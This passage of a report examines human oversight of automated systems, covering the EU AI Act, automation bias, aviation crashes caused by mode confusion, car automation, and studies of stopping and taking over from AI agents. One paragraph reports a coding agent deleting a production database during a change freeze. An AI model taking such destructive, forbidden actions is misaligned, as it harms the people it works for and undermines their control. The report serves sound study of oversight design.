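The Act originally set a start date of August 2, 2026, for most high-risk uses and August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so anyone who has to comply should check the current consolidated text.

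Of these requirements, relying on awareness has the weakest evidence. Mackworth's warning about the danger zone did not improve detection, and knowing the risks of AI agents didn't seem to make developers review them more closely. Telling overseers about automation bias takes little effort and is probably harmless, but it can't be relied on to keep them alert.

How well people monitor for anomalies depends heavily on the job. A recruiter who reviews applications one at a time, at her own pace, is more like the mammogram readers, who sustained their performance well. But the comparison may overstate how well she would do, because the readers examined the images themselves, while she may start from the machine's recommendation. An engineer who oversees the automatic control of a power grid is closer to Bainbridge's operator, and a legal duty to monitor won't make him better at noticing an event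 that occurs once a year. In both jobs, the power to override or stop the system is valuable if something prompts the person to use it.

Article 14 also has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If each misses 20% of false matches and they judge independently, both miss only 4%. If the second person sees the first one's answer and simply agrees, the pair still misses 20%. Having two reviewers does not guarantee independent judgments. In the English screening programme, two experts examined every mammogram, but most centres let the second see the first one's decision.

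The article requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A bank could measure the share its staff correct by inserting 200 credit decisions with known mistakes into a month's work, then repeat the test after they had used the system for a year.

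## Do people know who is in control and what their override did?

A bank clerk who reverses a machine's credit decision can see that the decision has changed, but the effects of many overrides are harder to see. The machine may resume sooner than the person expects, or the override may also switch off something else. Under Schmidt and Herrmann's principles, an interface should show whether an intervention is in force and what it has changed. Nobody has yet built a complete interface on those principles, so the evidence comes from pilots, drivers and users of AI agents, who share control with software that can change its behavior on its own.

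### Pilots and the mode display

An airliner shows the current modes of its autopilot and autothrottle as short labels on the main flight display. To find out whether pilots keep track of these labels, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) tracked the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight that included challenging automation events. The pilots watched basic flight readings far more than the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was on, and often missed mode changes the automation made by itself.

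Pilots sometimes read a label without working out what it meant for the aircraft. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, warn that looking at an indication may not ensure that a person understands it. A vibration on the wrist can announce a mode change, but the pilot still has to know what the new mode does. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) therefore recommends that displays also convey a mode's goals, how the system works in it, and what would make the system switch to another mode, most of which operators must remember if the display shows only a one-word label.

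### Asiana 214: an override that did too much

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The pilots had expected the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, to keep the aircraft fast enough. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) explains how it came to stop doing so:

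1. The aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change".
2. The aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so the new mode started a climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode labelled HOLD, in which it does not control speed.
4. He lowered the nose and kept descending with the engines idling. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD.

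The pilot pulled the throttle levers back to stop an unwanted climb and did not realise that this also turned off automatic speed control. The mode label, HOLD, may not have helped much even if he had read it. Informa Markets explains that in this mode the throttles disconnect from the motors that move them and stay where they are until the pilot or the flight control system commands a change. A pilot could easily take HOLD to mean that the autothrottle was holding the speed, when only the position of the levers was fixed.

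At 500 feet the airspeed was 137 knots, exactly the right approach speed, but it was falling rapidly, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. A quick glance at the speed would have reassured the crew just when they needed to abandon the approach. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the crash, the instructor called out "speed" at 90 feet, when it was down to 110 knots. At 1,200 feet a minute, the descent from 500 to 90 feet would have taken only about 20 seconds. The instructor added power, but too late for the aircraft to climb away.

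The crew also came close to restoring automatic speed control by accident. Each pilot had a flight director, which displays steering guidance, and Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both off and then turning one back on. If both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have switched to a mode that held 137 knots, but the crew turned one back on before the other was off. They had no obvious reason to connect a switch for steering guidance with airspeed.

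The NTSB blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach. It said the automation's complexity also contributed, as did poor descriptions of it in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have maintained a safe speed, and KQED reports that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem. The crew were also tired, and the pilot lacked practice at flying by hand, so a clearer label might not have prevented the crash.

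A speed warning could have helped even a pilot who misunderstood the modes, because it alerts the pilot to the speed itself, whichever mode produced it. The 777 had one, but its designers intended it for cruising flight. The NTSB wanted a warning for landing that accounted for altitude and the time engines need to respond.

### The 737 MAX: an override that kept expiring

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, software called MCAS kept pushing the nose down against the pilots' inputs. It did this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the captain's sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the other side. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the difference was about 59 degrees.

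The pilots could move the stabiliser back with electric trim switches on their control wheels, or cut off its motor with a separate pair of cutout switches. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) shows why neither override was as simple as it looked:

| What a pilot did | What it achieved | What could catch the pilot out |
|---|---|---|
| Used the trim switches | Stopped or reversed the nose-down movement | MCAS could act again after five seconds |
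| Turned the motor off | Stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser | The stabiliser stayed where it was, and the electric trim switches no longer worked |
| Turned the motor back on | Restored the electric trim switches | MCAS could act again too |

On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully reverse. The earlier corrections worked, which gave the crew reason to think they had dealt with the problem. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a continuous unwanted movement as a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, but the movement MCAS caused was harder to recognise because it stopped, responded to the pilots and then returned.

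The crew could see the nose dropping and a wheel in the cockpit turning as the stabiliser moved, and they could feel the controls getting heavier. But the bad sensor had also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings disagreed. Nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS as the cause of the movements.

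A different crew had managed the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight. The captain turned the stabiliser motor off. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, which showed him what the override was preventing. He turned the motor off again and flew on, trimming by hand. After landing, he told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light for control pressure. The NTSB's account does not list the stabiliser among the problems he reported, so the next crew apparently did not learn what he had found.

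The Ethiopian crew also turned the motor off, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. Judging by the flight data, they had turned the motor back on by about 32 seconds before impact, when they made two brief trim corrections. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing had tested pilots' responses by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, but it did not simulate the sensor failure, so its test pilots faced none of the accompanying alerts. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect a crew. It recommended that manufacturers assess all the alerts a failure could produce, and called for diagnostic tools that would direct pilots to the most urgent action. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt, quoted in AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, described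 a gap between the assumptions behind the design and what the crews experienced.

After the first crash, US regulators revised the flight manual to tell pilots to leave the motor off for the rest of the flight. Before regulators let the MAX carry passengers again in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed by too much. It can now act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Pilots also received simulator training, and an alert now appears when the sensors disagree. The software changes matter most here, because a pilot no longer has to discover that an override lasts only five seconds.

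### Which functions are on in a car?

A partly automated car can use separate functions to steer and to control its speed. If the steering function stops while the car keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, the driver may reasonably assume that the car is still steering. *Driving Towards Inclusion* (2024), a review of research on accessible automated vehicles, calls this kind of mistake mode confusion. A driver who is wrong about the car's mode is also wrong about her own role, and the review describes a risk that drivers will do other things because they believe the car is in control.

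Researchers have tried to detect this mistake in older drivers by tracking their gaze. The review reports that gaze could distinguish situations that drivers perceived as automated from those they perceived as manual. A car could use gaze to compare the mode the driver seems to believe is on with the actual mode, and alert the driver only when the two differ. This would spare drivers who already know the mode. But gaze is indirect evidence of belief, and a driver who looks at the road may still think the car is steering.

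Telling drivers the system's status and why they need to take over also seems to help. According to the same review, displays or spoken messages that did this led to good takeovers, lower perceived workload and more positive attitudes. Older drivers took longer than younger ones to get back into position to drive, so they may need the message sooner.

Another approach is to show drivers what the car has recognised. In *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results* (2021), 18 people drove a simulator that displayed the objects its partial automation had identified. The display improved their understanding of the system and kept reminding them of possible risks. For example, a driver could notice that the car had not recognised a parked van before she needed to brake for it. However, she would have to look at the display at the right moment, and a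 simulator study of 18 people is weak evidence that she would do so after months of uneventful driving.

Drivers can also feel a conflict over control through the steering wheel. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator study in which 24 drivers overtook other vehicles on a two-way road, using either shared or traded control of the steering. The automation sometimes failed silently, and drivers had to act to prevent a crash. The more a driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. This is only a correlation, and drivers cannot tell from the forces whether the car will give way. The paper recommends making interventions effortless and communicating clearly who has authority.

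### When the effect arrives late

Pilots and drivers usually feel the effect of an override within seconds, but someone adjusting the heating may wait half an hour and adjust it again in the meantime. In a simplified example, each notch on a heating control changes the room's temperature by 2°C, all at once, after 30 minutes. The room is at 18°C and its owner wants 20°C. She checks every 15 minutes and moves the control one notch whenever the room feels too cold or too warm.

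| Time | Room | What she does | Change still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | 18°C | Turns it up | +2°C |
| 7:15 | 18°C | Turns it up again | +4°C |
| 7:30 | 20°C | Nothing | +2°C |
| 7:45 | 22°C | Turns it down | −2°C |
| 8:00 | 22°C | Turns it down again | −4°C |
| 8:15 | 20°C | Nothing | −2°C |
| 8:30 | 18°C | Starts again | +2°C |

After 90 minutes and four adjustments, the room is as cold as it was at the start, although her first adjustment was all she needed. The thermometer was accurate throughout. At 7:30 it even showed the temperature she wanted, while another 2°C was on its way. She should have acted on a different number:

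expected temperature = temperature now + change still to come

At 7:15 this was 18 + 2 = 20°C, so no further action was needed. Bainbridge described how an experienced chemical plant operator can make this kind of allowance from memory and needs few actions. A householder who adjusts the heating twice a month gets little practice at this.

People make the same mistake even when they can see the numbers. In a 1989 study by John Sterman of MIT, players managed the stock of a simulated beer business in which orders took weeks to arrive. They ordered more while earlier orders were still on the way, then had too much stock, and their costs were on average about ten times as high as necessary. When the delay is short, people can often manage by waiting. Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell found in the 1960s that people operating a remote mechanical hand with a delay of a few seconds learned to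 make a small movement, wait for its result, and then make the next. This avoids overcorrection but is slow, and few people would wait half an hour between adjustments to a heating control.

A predictive display immediately shows the expected result of an operator's command. In 1990, Antal Bejczy and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory drew a simulated robot arm over the delayed camera picture of a real one. The simulated arm moved as soon as the operator did, and the real arm followed. In a simple tapping task with a long delay, the display substantially improved performance while the arm was moving freely. It helped less with depth, and Bejczy's team thought more general tasks would need two views or a stereoscopic picture.

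A heating control could do something similar by displaying "18°C now, 20°C by 7:30." If somebody has left a window open, the room will still be cold at 7:30 and the owner will know something is wrong. Without the forecast, she could easily mistake the cold for an ordinary delay and turn the heating up again. The rest of the household also needs to see the forecast, because one person may turn up the heating without knowing that another already has.

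### Stopping an AI agent halfway

AI agents can do a lot before their user sees the effects. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) found that software developers stopped an agent early in 39% of responses with more than three actions, compared with 9% of shorter ones. One developer disliked not being able to track exactly what the agent had edited and where. Longer responses also give people more time to intervene, so losing track probably explains only part of the difference.

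A user who presses "stop" may not know what happened to the action already under way. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that an agent could abort immediately or finish its current step, and that designers also need to provide for safe rollback after a person takes over. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database and its user stops it after 400. Aborting would leave the records split between two databases, while finishing the step would move all 1,000 even though she told it to stop. If the message reads only "stopped", she can't tell which happened.

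Automated systems sometimes report an action only after it is too late to override it. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 documented incidents. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes, then accurately reported to him what it had done. The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred both with agents that worked largely alone and with agents whose users took part in every step. They concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how an agent is set up, as well as on the model. The incidents came from public databases, which are useful for finding kinds of failure but not for estimating how common each one is.

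Complete takeovers appear to be rare. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), participants recalled the most consequential difficulty in each of 588 tasks done with agents. People helped resolve 76% of these difficulties, mostly by adding context, clarifying requirements, diagnosing the problem or changing the method. They edited part of the work in 3.2% of cases and took it over completely in 0.7%, or about four tasks. People therefore get little practice at taking over.

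Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (*(Im)Paired Programming*, 2026) tested what happens when a coding agent is no longer available. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples and had to write or adapt the code themselves. All of the students then had to add features with only the chatbot's help.

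The students who had used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but understood their code much less. They did slightly better at adding features because they started from better code, but did worse once the researchers adjusted for that advantage. The agent had summarised its work and shown every edit for approval, so the students had plenty of feedback. However, those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. Nobody had told the students that they would later have to work without the agent, which is close to normal use, since few people expect to take over.

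### Handing control back

After a takeover, the agent also has to find out what the person did. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes ten professional designers sharing a canvas with an agent that did not distinguish their edits from its own. The agent sometimes misread their changes or reversed them, much as MCAS reversed the pilots' trim. Designers who experienced this avoided intervening while the agent was running, even when they could see what needed changing.

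Son and colleagues then built an agent that tracked who had changed what, and updated its plan when a designer's edits conflicted with it or pointed in a new direction. Twelve other designers used it for 255 requests and worked alongside it in about a third of them. The two studies used different people and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the change helped. But the first study clearly supports recording who did what, because people have little reason to make a correction that the agent may undo.

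People also differ in whether they hand control back. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent. Some stepped in early, made a brief correction and returned control. Others intervened late and usually finished the job themselves. The first group needs an agent that can continue from their changes, while the second mainly needs to know what remains to be done. Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict when a person would intervene. In a live test, users rated agents with these predictions 36.8% more useful, which suggests that an agent can sometimes ask for help before the user has to interrupt.

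*DroidRetriever* (Bian, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that makes the return of control explicit. The user presses a button to take over, operates the phone normally, and taps "Return to Auto" when she is done. To protect passwords and other private information, the system does not record what she does while she is in control. It notes that she intervened, reads the screen again and works out how far the task has progressed. A dashboard puts an orange border around the screens where she intervened, so she can later tell her own part from the agent's.

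In a test with 22 people, participants intervened in about a third of tasks, taking fewer than three steps on average when they did. Most interventions corrected errors, but 12.5% came when the agent could have recovered by itself and the user did not trust it to. By reading the screen again, the agent can see where the user left off, but not necessarily why she made her changes. If she removed an expensive item from a shopping basket, the agent might add it again because it was on the original list. Briefly asking her what she wanted to change would avoid this without recording her every tap.

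### What to say about half-finished work

The most detailed evidence on half-finished work comes from agents taking over from other agents. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 programming tasks. Each time, a second agent continued from the same files, with different amounts of information about what the first had done. These are the results when both agents used the same model:

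| What the second agent received | Median actions and tool results | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 46.4% |
| Complete record of the earlier work | 41 | 52.5% |
| Free-form summary | 53 | 51.4% |
| Structured note | 55 | 50.8% |

A summary or structured note cut the effort almost in half, although the improvement in tasks solved was too small to be confident about. The complete record saved even more effort, but the median starting text was 87,000 characters long, compared with 10,000 for the structured note. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about an hour to read the longer text and seven minutes to read the shorter one, so only the note is practical for someone who has to take over quickly.

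The structured note lists the files the first agent changed, the leftover files that are not part of the program, the latest test and its result, what is still uncertain, the risks of undoing the changes, and how to check the work. Taking over from the files alone took the most work after a failed test and a first attempt at a repair, because the files do not show what the first agent tested or why it made its last change. In 61 of the 181 cases, the first agent had already solved the problem when it was interrupted, so the second mainly had to avoid breaking a working solution. KC and Budathoki also told the second agent to check the files before relying on the note. This is sensible advice for people too, because an agent that has misunderstood its task can write a clear but mistaken note.

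People may benefit less than agents from such notes because they read more slowly and may skim. They may also return to a screen after an hour and press a familiar button without reading anything. Jin and colleagues therefore want controls to keep the same meaning while the user is away. If an action is no longer available, the interface should show this instead of quietly giving the old button a new function.
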